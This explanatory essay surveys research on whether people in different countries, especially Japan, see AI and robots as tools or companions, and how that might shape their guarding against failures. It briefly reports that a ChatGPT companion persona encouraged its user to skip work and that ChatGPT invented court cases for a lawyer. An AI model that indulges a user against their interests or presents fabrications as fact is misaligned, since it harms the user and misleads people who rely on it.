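# AI as tool or companion across cultures, and the dangers people guard against

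## What the question asks and how it can be tested

Some people regard a chatbot or a robot as an instrument, like a calculator or a search engine, while others regard it as something closer to a colleague, friend or partner. Writers on technology have often tied this difference to geography, claiming that people in East Asia, and above all in Japan, welcome robots and AI as companions, while people in Europe and North America treat them as tools or fear them as threats. Researchers have tested parts of this claim since the 2000s, first with questionnaires about robots and more recently with studies of chatbots. Whether people see an AI system as a tool or a companion may also affect which of its faults they look out for.

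Steven Schwartz, a New York lawyer, used ChatGPT in early 2023 to research a passenger's injury claim against the airline Avianca. He assumed the site was "like, a super search engine" (Fortune, 2023). ChatGPT invented court decisions, and he cited them in his brief. The judge, Castel (2023), wrote in *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* that Schwartz could not find the full text of one decision but submitted it to the court anyway. When the airline's lawyers reported that they could not locate the cases either, Schwartz assumed that the cases were unpublished or hard to access. "I just never thought it could be made up," he testified. Castel found that the lawyers had acted in bad faith, based on their conscious avoidance and misleading statements.

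Yurina Noguchi, a call centre operator in Japan, held a wedding ceremony in October 2025 with Klaus, a persona she had built in ChatGPT from a video game character. A year earlier, she had taken ChatGPT's advice about her troubled relationship with her human fiancé and decided to end the engagement. By her own account in Reuters' *AI romance blooms as Japan woman weds virtual partner of her dreams* (2025), she is a careful user. She had cut her use from more than ten hours a day to under two, and had added prompts to stop the persona encouraging her to skip work. These safeguards limit how long she uses ChatGPT and how much it indulges her, but they would not help her judge whether its advice about her life was good.

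The intuition is that people who see AI as a tool are likely to miss errors that familiar tools do not make, such as a fluently written fabrication, while people who see it as a friend may watch over the friendship and miss that the friend's advice is poor. Two cases cannot test this. Noguchi's case does not fit the intuition neatly, because she took the advice before Klaus existed, when ChatGPT may have been only an adviser to her. An American lawyer and a Japanese bride also do not represent their countries. A wedding planner in the same Reuters report had officiated for a woman who flew in from Australia to marry a manga character.

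### Framings, failures and guarding

*Tool framing* means seeing an AI system as an instrument that a person directs, and *companion framing* means seeing it as a social partner in a relationship with a person. Much of the difference concerns control. *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026) contrasts tools, which operate under clear human control, with companions, which imply a partner with some autonomy. Neither framing is the same as liking or fearing AI, since someone can dread a powerful tool. A survey of how warmly people feel about robots therefore does not show whether they see robots as tools or companions.

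Whether an AI is a tool or a companion also depends more on the user than on the product. *Digital Companionship* (Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 202 heavy users of ChatGPT and of Replika, an app sold as a companion, and interviewed 30. Some people used Replika as a writing assistant, and some confided in ChatGPT. Many were deeply attached to a chatbot but denied that it had real human qualities. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025) analysed a Reddit community whose members tended to form relationships with AI without setting out to. Any attempt to sort whole countries into tool users and companion users has to account for individuals who are both.

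A *failure mode* is a particular way in which the use of AI goes wrong, such as an unchecked error or an unhealthy attachment. *Guarding* is what people do against it, such as checking an answer, limiting their hours, or passing a law. Worry alone is not guarding. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), which tabulates experiments on AI errors, distinguishes scepticism (doubting an answer) from verification (checking it) and reliance (acting on it). Schwartz made a weak check without being sceptical, then relied on the answer although the check had failed. A questionnaire is not enough to measure such behaviour. For *The Decision to Verify* (2026), researchers gave people a chatbot to help with a question-answering task and recorded the web addresses they visited. This let the researchers count the checks and see whether people had used a web search or another AI.

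Framing may bear on guarding in three matters:

- *Oversight* is people's ability and readiness to direct, check, correct or stop an AI system.
- *Attachment* becomes a failure mode when it grows into *emotional dependence*, which is attachment strong enough to harm the user or displace human relationships.
- *Deference* is accepting an AI system's advice or decision without judging it oneself. It does no damage when the advice is right. Acting on AI output that is wrong is *over-reliance*.

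Dependence can be hard to tell from benefit, because the same conversations can produce both. One participant in *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) told a chatbot that it had helped keep her alive, and later told it that she felt guilty for not spending enough time with it.

People who use AI as a tool may risk becoming dependent on it, as well as missing its errors. In a four-week trial reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day, on personal topics, impersonal topics, or whatever they liked. They scored dependence from 1 to 5, based on people's distress at separation from the chatbot and their sense of needing it. People who saw the chatbot as a friend reported slightly more dependence at the end, but the researchers had not assigned that perception,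 so the dependence may have come first. Among people who spent longest with the chatbot, having impersonal conversations was associated with more dependence than having open-ended ones.

### The four links

The question is whether culture shapes how people see AI, and whether that in turn shapes what they guard against. The answer is yes only if four separate claims are true.

1. Countries differ in framing: people in one are likelier than people in another to see AI as a companion.
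2. Culture causes the difference, and wealth, exposure to the technology, language or habits of answering questionnaires do not.
3. The framing changes what people expect of AI, including how they expect it to go wrong.
4. The expectation changes what people do.

Each claim needs its own kind of study. A survey in several countries can show that framings differ, but it cannot by itself show why. Testing whether a framing changes expectations and conduct requires experiments, which researchers can run in a single country. *Do You Trust It... or Check It?* (2026) describes one such experiment. Children receive the same partly correct suggestions from an AI agent, phrased either in a friendly, let's-look-together style or in a neutral, tool-like one, and the researchers observe how the children verify them. A clear result would support the last two links but would not test the first two.

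Writers often present evidence for one link as if it supported all four. For example, a survey finds that people in some country feel warmer towards robots, and a commentator attributes this to religion or comic books, then infers that people there will trust machines too readily. Only the survey finding rests on data. Careful authors make clear which claims are conjecture. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, cite an argument that the English word "intelligence" carries connotations of domination, whereas the Japanese term for AI includes emotion and sociality. They suggest that such framings "may partly explain" why people in Asian countries appreciate machines more. That is a conjecture about the second link, and the survey behind it concerns attitudes across countries, so it supports at most the first link. They add that direct cross-cultural studies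 of what people want from AI remain scarce.

### How large a gap is

When a survey does find a gap between two countries, its size matters more than its existence. The usual measure is the *effect size*, *d*:

d = (average in country A − average in country B) ÷ spread of individual answers

The spread is the standard deviation, roughly how far a typical person's answer lies from their country's average. *A New Way to Look at the Data* (Hanel, Maio and Manstead, 2018) recommends converting *d* into the share of answers that two groups have in common. If answers in both groups follow bell curves of the same width, that share is 2Φ(−d/2), where Φ(x) is the proportion of a standard bell curve below x. Under the same assumption, *d* also gives the chance that a random person from the higher-scoring country outscores a random person from the other, which would be 50% if the countries did not differ.

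| Effect size (d) | Answers in common | Chance that the person from the higher-scoring country scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 92% | 56% |
| 0.5 | 80% | 64% |
| 0.8 | 69% | 71% |
| 1.0 | 62% | 76% |

Hanel and colleagues use the example of trust in science among 2,202 Americans and 911 Yemenis. The Yemenis trusted it more, by *d* = 0.51, and a gap that large would arise by chance less than once in ten thousand times. But the two groups' answers overlapped by 80%. With samples in the thousands, nearly any difference is statistically significant, which means only that chance is unlikely to have produced it. The widest gap on this question among 60 countries, between India and Libya, was *d* = 1.60, with an overlap of 42%. Even there, the average Indian answer was above the middle of the scale. Similarly, people in the country that ranks last in warmth towards robots may still be fond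 of them.

Differences in how countries frame AI also lead to smaller differences in behaviour. Suppose that two countries differ in framing by *d* = 0.5, that framing correlates with expectations at 0.3, and that expectations correlate with checking at 0.3. These numbers are invented, though correlations of that size are respectable in psychology. If framing is the only reason the countries differ in checking, the expected gap in checking is 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.045. Behaviour in the two countries would overlap by 98%, and a researcher would need nearly 8,000 people in each to have a good chance of detecting the difference. A large national difference in how people guard against AI would therefore suggest that something besides framing, such as law or price, affects their behaviour.

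### Where a gap can come from

Some gaps arise from the way researchers ask. Psychologists separate *explicit attitudes*, which people state, from *implicit attitudes*, which researchers infer from timed tests of how quickly people pair, say, pictures of robots with pleasant or threatening words, and the two can differ. Even stated views change with the form of the question. In *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), 11.8% of chatbot users chose companionship when asked to pick their main reason for using chatbots, but 51.0% of the same people used terms such as "friend" or "companion" when they described the relationship in their own words.

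*From tools to thieves* (Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues, 2025) asked some 12,000 Americans, between May 2023 and August 2024, to complete the phrase "AI is like" in their own words. About 10% named a tool, such as a calculator or a Swiss Army knife, and 2% named a friend. Age, gender, ethnicity, date and use of AI accounted for 12% of the variation in trust in AI, and adding the metaphors and the human qualities they implied raised this to 21%. This is a correlation, and trust may shape the metaphor as easily as the reverse. The 2% who named a friend and the 51% who used companion words were different people answering different questions, so a comparison that put one question to Americans and the other to Japanese people could not show how the two groups differ.

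Results also depend on who answers. Many recent studies recruit from online panels, whose members sign up to take surveys for pay. Cheng and colleagues' panel matched the American population on gender, ethnicity, education and age, but it still consisted of people who do online surveys. Such samples are less representative where fewer people are online, or where a study admits only English speakers. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale analysed answers from 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers in 75 countries. That is an average of 20 per country, and the average was lower outside Britain and the United States, which had larger samples.

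Translation can also produce a gap, because words with the same dictionary meaning may call up different ideas, as the argument about the Japanese term for AI implies. People can agree on a word but mean different things by it. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale describe an international study in which people in several countries wanted AI in education to be accessible. Nigerian participants meant that its output should be good, while Japanese and German participants meant that it should adapt to the learner.

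*Answering styles* are harder to spot. Imagine two countries in which 70 of every 100 people would be comfortable telling a chatbot their worries and 30 would not. A survey has five answers, from 1 for "strongly disagree" to 5 for "strongly agree". People in the first country speak bluntly and choose 5 or 1, while people in the second avoid the ends of the scale and choose 4 or 2. The averages are 3.8 and 3.4, a gap of about *d* = 0.28, although people in both countries are equally comfortable. If only 30 in 100 were comfortable in both countries, the second would have the higher average, 2.6 against 2.2. Reporting the share of people who agree, instead of the average, avoids this particular error.

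People in different countries do answer surveys in different styles. *What if fully agree doesn't mean the same thing across cultures?* (Harzing, 2017) compared 26 countries and found that Japan had the lowest tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content and the highest use of the midpoint. Japanese respondents may therefore look cool towards robots when a statement praises robots, and relaxed when a statement criticises them. Using seven-point scales instead of five-point ones reduced such differences but did not remove them. The distortion can be small. Among school students in Japan, Taiwan, Canada and the United States, it generally did not change comparisons of average answers. A style of answering can also be part of a culture. In *Cultural Differences in Response Styles*, dialectical thinking, a readiness to accept that opposite claims may both hold some truth, accounted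 for cultural differences in moderate and ambivalent answers. A researcher who corrects for all moderation may therefore also remove real ambivalence about AI.

Any gap that survives all this is still a gap between countries, not necessarily between cultures. Vas Taras, Piers Steel and Bradley Kirkman pooled 558 studies of work-related values and found that about 80% of the variation lay within countries. Within Malaysia, Harzing found that ethnic Chinese and Malay respondents answered surveys in distinctly different ways. Countries also differ in income, age, schooling, and how many robots or chatbots their people have encountered. Any of these could produce a difference in framing that has nothing to do with religion or tradition.

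To establish a cultural explanation, a researcher has to name the trait that supposedly causes the difference, measure it in individuals, and check two things. Within each country, people with more of the trait should see AI differently from people with less of it, and the gap between countries should narrow once the comparison accounts for the trait. The research on dialectical thinking tested a cultural explanation of answering styles this way. Comparing national averages cannot test such an explanation of companionship with machines, however large the samples.

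## The claim that Japan loves robots, and the first comparisons, 1980s to 2015

The best-known claim about national differences in attitudes to machines is that the Japanese love robots and Westerners fear them. Its classic statement comes from Osamu Tezuka, the cartoonist who created the robot hero Astro Boy. He said the Japanese do not set humans apart from the world around them, and "we accept robots easily along with the wide world about us", as they accept insects and rocks. He said Westerners doubted robots as pseudohumans, while the Japanese response was "simply quiet acceptance". Joi Ito, then director of the MIT Media Lab, repeated the remark in a 2018 Wired essay, "Why Westerners Fear Robots and the Japanese Do Not", which Green Shinto's *Robot animism* reproduces.

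The claim that Japan loves robots spread in the 1980s, when the country led the world in industrial robots. Reporters in 1982 described Shinto priests blessing factory robots. Ito remembers a Japanese professor who, at a meeting late in that decade, showed a picture of a factory robot with a cap and a name, whose workmates treated it as a colleague. The professor contrasted these workers with the Luddites, who smashed automated looms in the nineteenth century because the looms were taking their jobs. He argued that believers in Shinto, Japan's native religion, hold that spirits live in everything, including rocks and tools, so humans are not special and a robot is one more inhabitant of the world.

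Writers also point to fiction. Astro Boy, whose comic ran from 1951 to 1981, feels human emotions and fights crime, while Western audiences grew up with *Frankenstein* and *The Terminator*. This contrast depends largely on which stories one picks. Astro Boy's inventor builds him to replace his own son and then rejects him, which resembles the plot of *Frankenstein*. The anthropologist Jennifer Robertson recounts in *Robots of the Rising Sun* (The American Interest, 2010) that Karel Čapek's *R.U.R.*, the Czech play about manufactured slaves that introduced the word "robot", set off a robot boom in Japanese popular culture after its Tokyo production in 1924. Šabanović writes in *Inventing Japan's 'robotics culture'* (2014) that popular Japanese pictures of the 1930s showed threatening machines arriving from abroad.

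Those who believe in the contrast disagree about its cause. Ito took Tezuka's remark to be about Buddhism, and the professor credited Shinto. A Japanese writer, Yamamoto, argued in 1983 that neo-Confucian thinkers had not separated mind from matter, so a thinking machine did not offend anyone. Shinto is specific to Japan, but Buddhism and Confucianism also shaped China and Korea, so if either were the cause, people there should welcome robots as readily as the Japanese do.

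### How state and industry promoted the image

Robertson, who spent years interviewing Japanese roboticists and officials, traced much of the enthusiasm to Japan's ageing, shrinking population. Japanese politicians have preferred robots to immigrants. Robertson cites survey data from the economy ministry in which elderly people preferred robot carers to foreign ones, though they preferred their own children to either. That result may reflect their feelings about foreigners more than their feelings about robots. In February 2007 Shinzo Abe's government introduced Innovation 25, a plan for Japanese life in 2025, with $26 billion over ten years for robot technology. Under the plan, household robots would watch over children and elderly relatives, and women, freed from housework, would have more babies. In a later book, Robertson described the plan as "advanced technology in the service of traditionalism".

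In The American Interest, however, Robertson put Shinto first among the cultural reasons for Japan's benign image of robots, and called robots living things within the Shinto universe. She based this on Shinto doctrine and old traditions of puppetry and mechanical dolls, which don't establish what people today believe about robots in their homes. In a later interview with CaMP Anthropology, she warned anthropologists, as well as roboticists, against hyping robots.

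Selma Šabanović, who studies how people and robots interact, spent four months in 2005 at a government laboratory in Japan and interviewed 25 researchers at other laboratories. That year the World Expo in Aichi drew over 22 million visitors and featured about a hundred robots. At the entrance to the robot pavilion, the organisers displayed *karakuri*, clockwork dolls from the Edo period (1600–1867), as the ancestors of modern robots. The dolls had fallen into relative obscurity and resurfaced in the 1960s, when people wanted to answer the charge that Japan had borrowed its technology from elsewhere. Šabanović calls this an invented tradition, a recent custom presented as ancient. She draws on critical studies that attribute the image of a robot-loving nation to continuing efforts by government, industry and universities to win public acceptance.

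Promotion of this kind does not prove that the public was reluctant, since companies also advertise things that people already like. But it makes an official's or a roboticist's statement about what "the Japanese" feel poor evidence, because the speaker often has something to promote. Such promotion has continued. *Staging the Robot*, which draws on fourteen months of fieldwork at robotics laboratories in Japan and Britain in 2022 and 2023, attributes similar narratives about care robots to the state, industry, media and academia, which often overlook the people expected to use the machines.

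Many roboticists invoked religion themselves. A professor at Waseda University in Tokyo told Šabanović that a strong idea of animism let the Japanese, Koreans and Chinese imagine a mind in stones, trees and artificial things, which many Europeans and Americans could not do. She interviewed in English and acknowledges that a foreign interviewer may have prompted talk of culture, but she found the same theme in publications and everyday laboratory work. *Does Japan really have robot mania?* (MacDorman, Vasudevan and Ho, 2008) reports that Japanese researchers commonly gave Shinto animism as a reason for the country's acceptance of robots, but none admitted to believing in it personally and they attributed the belief to their compatriots.

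The designers of HRP-2, a humanoid for construction sites and homes, had a more practical view of what the public would accept. They considered modelling it on Astro Boy, Japan's favourite robot companion, but decided against this mainly because his round, slim body left too little room for the parts. They also feared that people would complain if he were put to work. "We cannot make him work, since he is just a boy," one of them told Šabanović. They turned instead to the designer of *Patlabor*, an animated series in which robots do municipal and industrial jobs.

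### Techno-animism and its critics

The idea that the Japanese extend animism to machines is called *techno-animism*. The philosopher Kureha traced its history in a Japanese-language critique, *日本人とロボット* ("The Japanese and Robots"), 呉羽 (2021). The earliest version Kureha found is a lecture that the anthropologist Tadao Umesao gave at an industrial design congress in Kyoto in 1973. Umesao argued that as development spread over the countryside, the gods had moved into buildings, machines and tools. He cited the New Year decorations people hung on their cars and the rice cakes they offered to their telephones and televisions. Another anthropologist, Takuji Okuno, coined the term in 1983, and a 2006 book on Japanese pop culture by the American anthropologist Anne Allison made it widely known.

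Kureha divides the theory into an observation, an explanation and an evaluation, and finds all three doubtful. The observation is that the Japanese, unlike Westerners, see souls in man-made things and feel friendly towards them. But a person can do either without the other. Someone who hits a television because the picture is bad treats it like a living thing but is violent towards it. In Japanese folklore, old tools acquire spirits and sometimes curse people. Surveys do suggest that belief in such spirits is more common in Japan. Japanese respondents were more likely than British and Irish students to say that living and lifeless things have life or a spirit, and more likely than American students to say that a soul can dwell in an object. On friendliness, Kureha concludes that the comparisons of robot attitudes described below do not support the theory.

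According to the explanation, Japanese ease with machines comes from an old harmony with nature. Kureha disputes this using environmental history. The Japanese felled forests on a huge scale long before industrialization, and when timber ran short in the early modern period, the shogun's government and the villages restricted logging and replanted for practical reasons, not out of love of nature. Memorial rites for whales, which writers often cite as a sign of harmony, came from dread of the animals. This evidence weakens the idea of harmony more than the idea of animism, since people can believe that a forest has spirits and still cut it down.

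Animism has been praised for preparing Japan for a society shared with robots. Kureha replies that this praise can hide uncomfortable facts. In 2011 the city of Nanto gave Paro, a therapeutic robot shaped like a baby seal, an entry in a family register, with its Japanese inventor as father. Foreigners who have lived in Japan for many years cannot have such a register unless they take Japanese citizenship. It is unclear whether animism explains why Japanese workers accepted factory robots in the 1980s, because large firms offered lifetime employment. Workers with guaranteed jobs have less reason to resist machines, whatever their religion. MacDorman and colleagues also point to job security, noting that Japanese companies retrained workers whom robots displaced, while American companies more often dismissed them. Researchers began to test directly whether animism affects attitudes to robots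 only after 2015.

### The Negative Attitudes toward Robots Scale

Until the 2000s, this debate had proceeded with few measurements of what ordinary people thought. The instrument that changed this was the *Negative Attitudes toward Robots Scale* (NARS), which the Japanese psychologist Tatsuya Nomura and his colleagues introduced in 2004. Respondents rate 14 statements from 1, "strongly disagree", to 5, "strongly agree". They include "I would feel relaxed talking with robots" and "I would feel uneasy if robots really had emotions", and another voices concern that robots would be a bad influence on children. Researchers reverse the scores of the friendly statements and average the answers into three subscales:

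- attitude towards interacting with robots
- attitude towards the social influence of robots
- attitude towards emotions in interaction with robots

A higher score is more negative on each.

Nomura's group built the scale by collecting people's free answers about robots, sorting them into categories and turning these into statements. They then gave the statements to large Japanese samples and formed the subscales using factor analysis, a method for finding which questions people answer alike. The subscales reflect Japanese worries, so in *Examining the Frankenstein Syndrome*, Syrdal, Nomura and colleagues doubt that scores are comparable across countries. Even when the translation is good, they argue, the concepts themselves may be specific to one culture.

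The scale's consistency gives some support for it. Cronbach's alpha, a measure of consistency, approaches 1 when people who agree with one statement reliably agree with the others, and many researchers will not use a scale below 0.70. The social influence subscale reached 0.78 in Japan but only 0.66 when Bartneck, Suzuki and colleagues (2007), in *The influence of people's culture and prior experiences with Aibo*, gave it to people in seven countries. The emotion subscale was weak in both cases, at 0.65 in Japan and 0.60 in the seven-country sample.

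Another criticism is that most NARS statements voice a misgiving, so a low score shows only that a person lacks those misgivings. Someone who adores robots and someone who sees them as appliances can both score low, so the scale cannot separate companion framing from tool framing. Japanese respondents' reluctance to agree with statements, noted earlier, would also lower their scores, while their preference for the midpoint of 3 would raise them, because most national averages fall below it.

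### Seven countries and a robot dog

Bartneck and colleagues collected NARS answers from 467 people, 237 recruited at universities and 230 through online communities for fans of Aibo, Sony's robot dog. The national averages follow, with the most favourable answers on interaction at the top.

| Country | People | Share who were Aibo fans | Interaction | Social influence | Emotions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
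| United States | 59 | 63% | 1.49 | 2.32 | 2.77 |
| Britain | 58 | 50% | 1.67 | 2.71 | 2.62 |
| Japan | 135 | 60% | 1.75 | 2.63 | 2.84 |
| Netherlands | 41 | 32% | 2.05 | 2.61 | 2.71 |
| Germany | 109 | 38% | 2.10 | 2.94 | 2.49 |
| China | 44 | 55% | 2.17 | 2.83 | 2.60 |
| Mexico | 21 | 24% | 3.64 | 3.09 | 2.30 |

The Americans were the least negative about interacting with robots, and the Japanese were no more relaxed about it than the British. Bartneck and colleagues concluded that, contrary to popular belief, the Japanese were concerned about robots' impact on society and particularly about the emotional side of interacting with them. They suggested that greater exposure had made the Japanese more aware of robots' shortcomings. The averages support the point about emotions better than the point about society. The Japanese had the most negative average of the seven groups on emotions, though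 it clearly differed only from the Germans'. On social influence, they were less negative than the Germans and about level with the Dutch. An earlier study by the same researchers, with Chinese, Dutch and Japanese respondents, had found the Japanese the most worried about social influence, so that result was not consistent between the two studies.

Whether the Germans or the Japanese seem friendlier to robots depends on which subscale a researcher uses. The Germans were more negative about interaction (*d* of about 0.47), and the Japanese were more negative about emotions (*d* of about 0.40). On both subscales, the two countries' answers overlapped by more than 80%. The Chinese were also significantly more negative than the Japanese about interacting with robots, which makes it harder to credit Buddhism or Confucianism for Japanese attitudes, since China shares both traditions.

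The ranking also partly depends on who answered. Aibo fans were less negative than other respondents on all three subscales, and the national averages mix the two groups in different proportions. The American sample had the largest share of fans and the Mexican sample the smallest. Mexico's score on interaction also lies about *d* = 2.7 from the American one, far beyond the widest gap in trust in science among 60 countries, which was 1.6. The sample included only 21 Mexicans, five of them Aibo fans, so a fault in the sample or the translation is a more likely explanation than a uniquely Mexican dread of robots. Bartneck and colleagues themselves advised caution about the Mexican result.

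In a question that came close to asking about framing, Bartneck and colleagues asked the Aibo fans whether robots reminded them of humans, animals or machines. Of the 230 fans, 188 said machines, even though they had joined an online community about a robot dog. Those who said machines were more negative about robots' social influence and emotions than those who said animals, though only 25 people said animals. Fans who had played with an Aibo were also less negative than those who had not, but this may be because people who already like robots are more likely to seek one out.

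### What professors said and how fast they sorted

Almost all the early comparisons relied on self-reports, as Diana, Kawahara and colleagues later complained in *A Cross-Cultural Comparison on Implicit and Explicit Attitudes Towards Artificial Agents* (2022). MacDorman and colleagues were an exception. They suspected that Japanese respondents might repeat the popular view that Japan is robot-friendly, or hide misgivings to fit in. They emailed random samples of faculty at Indiana University and Osaka University, and 479 Americans and 237 Japanese took part. Each was asked to fill in a questionnaire and take two Implicit Association Tests.

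In one of these tests, a person sorts silhouettes of robots, people, weapons and harmless objects by pressing one of two keys. In one round, robots and weapons share a key, and people and harmless objects share the other. In another round, robots share a key with harmless objects, and people share one with weapons. Someone who associates robots with weapons should be faster when the two share a key. The other test uses unpleasant and pleasant words instead of weapons and harmless objects.

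MacDorman and colleagues compared only men, because 95% of the Japanese respondents were male. On the questionnaire, Japanese men felt warmer towards robots than American men did, with average ratings of 0.94 and 0.42 on a scale from −5 (very cold) to +5 (very warm). Both groups rated their feelings towards people at about 1.2, and both preferred people to robots, the Americans more strongly. In the timed test, both groups associated pleasant words more with people than with robots, by the same margin. Both also associated weapons more with robots than with people, the Americans somewhat more strongly.

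The gap between the questionnaire answers and the timed test results has more than one possible explanation. Kureha suggests that Japanese society may put pressure on people to say they like robots. MacDorman and colleagues acknowledge that the timed test can pick up associations from the surrounding culture that a person does not share. American robotics funding has gone more into defence, so an Indiana professor might link robots with weapons without fearing them. On the questionnaire, the Japanese and American answers differed by only about half a point on an eleven-point scale. MacDorman and colleagues concluded that this did not amount to robot mania, and that retraining, a large supply of engineers and government policy better explained why Japan had so many robots.

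Respondents may also have understood the word "robot" differently. In MacDorman and colleagues' data, professors who said they were not at all familiar with robots rated their warmth towards them at 1.53, against 0.45 among the rest. The researchers suggest that the first group was imagining characters from popular culture, while those who worked with robots were thinking of programmable laboratory equipment. If so, some respondents were rating a companion and others a tool. The Japanese reported far more experience with robots than the Americans, so the two national averages may reflect attitudes to different things.

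### Letting people answer in their own words

Syrdal and colleagues asked 335 people, 130 in Britain and 205 in Japan, to describe in their own words how they felt about humanoid robots becoming widespread, and what such robots should and should not do. They sorted the written answers into categories and checked that different coders sorted them alike. They wanted to examine the researcher Frédéric Kaplan's argument that Western culture, unlike Japanese culture, treats making humanlike machines as a transgression. They call this attitude the Frankenstein Syndrome.

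The Japanese turned out to be more worried than the British. Only 29% of them expressed no negative feeling, compared with 52% of the British. Harm to people's minds or society, such as laziness, unemployment or a loss of human meaning, was mentioned by 38% of the Japanese and 13% of the British. The Japanese also named specific benefits more often, by 47% to 27%. A single score for how much people liked robots would have hidden that the Japanese had more to say both for and against them.

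The two groups differed on what robots should not do. Among the British who named such tasks, 71% chose work that seemed to need human qualities, such as caring, empathy or making decisions, compared with 41% of the Japanese. The Japanese more often ruled out war and crime, which people should not engage in either. Of the early studies' findings, these come closest to showing what people want to keep under human control. They fit the interpretation that the British saw a humanoid as a tool with a proper place, while the Japanese saw it as another member of society, bound by society's rules. Syrdal and colleagues themselves suggest the part about the Japanese. The interpretation depends on how they coded answers from volunteers. The British sample came from people who had taken part in robot experiments and passed the questionnaire to their acquaintances, while most of the Japanese were students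 who answered it after lectures.

### France, Germany and the remaining studies

Destephe, Brandao and colleagues (2015), in *Walking in the uncanny valley*, showed 47 French and 22 Japanese people short videos of a humanoid robot walking in a happy, sad or neutral manner. They predicted that the Japanese would find the robot less eerie, on the grounds that Buddhism and Shinto connect the natural with the artificial. In answer to general questions based on MacDorman's questionnaire, the French said they felt warmer towards robots and safer with them than the Japanese did. One of the researchers, Atsuo Takanishi of Waseda University, had told Šabanović that the Japanese treat everything in the universe as if it had a soul.

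Japanese respondents reported more warmth toward robots than Americans did on MacDorman's questions, but less than the French did on similar questions in the later study. France may be more robot-friendly than the United States, but it is at least as likely that the results differ because the studies surveyed very different groups, one of professors at two universities and the other of people who answered an online call about robots.

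A later online study compared more directly how people frame robots. Its 36 Japanese and 66 German participants each saw photographs of one of two home robots, and rated how far it would be like a tool, a machine, a friend or a pet, among other roles. Both nationalities saw the robots more as machines and tools than as companions. The Japanese had a stronger general tendency to anthropomorphise and credited the robots with more capacity to feel, as the animism argument would predict. Yet they were less willing than the Germans to accept the robots in their surroundings, and tended to trust them less. Kureha distinguishes seeing a mind in a thing from being friendly towards it, and the Japanese respondents showed more of the first attitude without more of the second. The trust questions had low internal consistency among the Japanese, so that part of the result is weak.

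Kureha also describes studies of students from the same years. In 2008 Nomura and colleagues found that Korean and American students held strong positive and negative images of robots, while Japanese students did not hold strong images of either kind. In 2014 Haring and colleagues found Japanese and European students about equally positive. The Japanese students did show a greater preference for humanoid robots, and a 2015 comparison of Japan and Britain found the same. This may be a national difference, but a general fondness for man-made things would not explain why the preference is limited to robots that look like people.

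### What the samples could rule out

Even the small samples would have been informative about a large difference if they had been drawn at random from each population. With 47 French and 22 Japanese people, the margin of error on the gap is about ±0.5 in *d*. If Japanese people were really warmer toward robots by *d* = 0.8, a large gap by the usual standards, the French would come out ahead by chance in about one such study in a thousand.

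The samples were not random, and the margin of error does not account for that. It measures only chance variation, so recruiting more Aibo fans would have made the American average more precise but no more representative of Americans. Students, professors and members of robot forums are younger, better educated or fonder of gadgets than other people in their countries, and this bias may differ from country to country. The studies can therefore count against a contrast as strong as the one Tezuka described, which should appear in almost any pair of groups. They found Japanese respondents ahead of Americans on one questionnaire, behind the French on a similar one, and more worried than the British in free answers. They cannot rule out a moderate difference between whole populations in either direction, and they included few older people, for whom the Japanese government intended many of its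 robots.

These comparisons provided even less evidence about religion. Bartneck, MacDorman, Syrdal and Destephe all discussed Japanese traditions in explaining why attitudes might differ, but none of their teams reported asking respondents whether they believed objects have spirits and checking whether those who did liked robots more.

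## Better measures and rival explanations, 2016 to 2023

The early surveys compared countries' average questionnaire scores, mostly from people who were easy to recruit. Between 2016 and 2023 researchers added timed tests, experiments and much larger samples. Some also measured the beliefs and experiences that writers had credited with making the Japanese fond of robots, to check whether people who held those beliefs more strongly or had more of those experiences liked robots more.

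### Attitudes on paper and against the clock

Diana and colleagues gave Dutch and Japanese volunteers the NARS and then Implicit Association Tests, in two online experiments. The timed tests worked like MacDorman's, with people sorting photographs of robots and human faces alongside good and bad words. Each person gets a score:

D = (average time when robots share a key with good words − average time when robots share a key with bad words) ÷ spread of the person's response times

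If someone averages 900 milliseconds when robots are paired with good words and 800 with bad ones, and the spread of their response times is 400, D is 0.25. A score of about 0.15 counts as a slight preference for humans, 0.35 as moderate and 0.65 as strong.

Diana and colleagues reported that the Japanese had a more positive explicit attitude towards robots than the Dutch, but that the two groups did not differ implicitly. The evidence for the explicit difference is weak. In the first experiment, with people aged 17 to 30, the Japanese averaged 38.0 on the whole questionnaire and the Dutch 43.6, on a scale from 14 (least negative) to 70 (most negative). After the researchers allowed for age and education, chance alone would produce such a gap about 5% of the time, which is the usual limit for significance. In the second experiment, with older people, the figure was about 9%. The averages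 printed for that experiment, 36.3 for the Japanese and 36.1 for the Dutch, show the Japanese as slightly more negative. The results on the three subscales imply a Dutch average about two points higher, so one of the published figures must be wrong.

The subscale results also differ between the experiments. The Dutch were clearly more negative than the Japanese only about emotions in interaction with robots in the first experiment, and only about interacting with robots in the second. If the Japanese were generally more at ease with robots, the difference should appear on the same subscale both times, unless age changes what people worry about.

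Many volunteers also dropped out. Of the 669 people counted in the abstract, only 320 completed both the questionnaire and the timed tests (56% of the Dutch recruits and 42% of the Japanese). If people who were bored or annoyed by the subject were more likely to leave, the Japanese who remained could be friendlier to robots than the full group who signed up.

In the timed test, both Dutch and Japanese participants slightly preferred humans. The Dutch preference was stronger in the first experiment (0.33 against 0.19) and the Japanese preference in the second (0.29 against 0.25), but neither difference was significant. With about 80 people per country, each experiment was likely to detect a difference only if it was roughly *d* = 0.45 or larger. The results are therefore evidence against a large implicit difference, but a small one could have gone undetected.

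Dutch participants who gave more negative answers on the questionnaire also showed a stronger preference for humans in the timed test, with correlations between 0.23 and 0.31. Among Japanese participants, the two measures were unrelated. This could be because Japanese answers partly reflect what people think they ought to say about robots, as Kureha suspected, or because the timed test worked less well in Japan.

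### What fifty studies add up to

Lim, Rooksby and Cross (2020), in *Social Robots on a Global Stage*, reviewed 50 studies of how culture affects people's expectations of robots and their reactions to them. They found no simple division between East and West. They warned that the studies used such different methods, and had such low statistical power (the probability of detecting a real difference), that their results may not generalise. One study compared how far away 12 German and 12 Arab participants liked a robot to stand. Groups that small have a good chance of detecting a difference only if it is about *d* = 1.2 or larger, which would be very large for a difference between countries. Small studies also tend to overestimate differences, because only the largest gaps, some of them due to chance, reach statistical significance.

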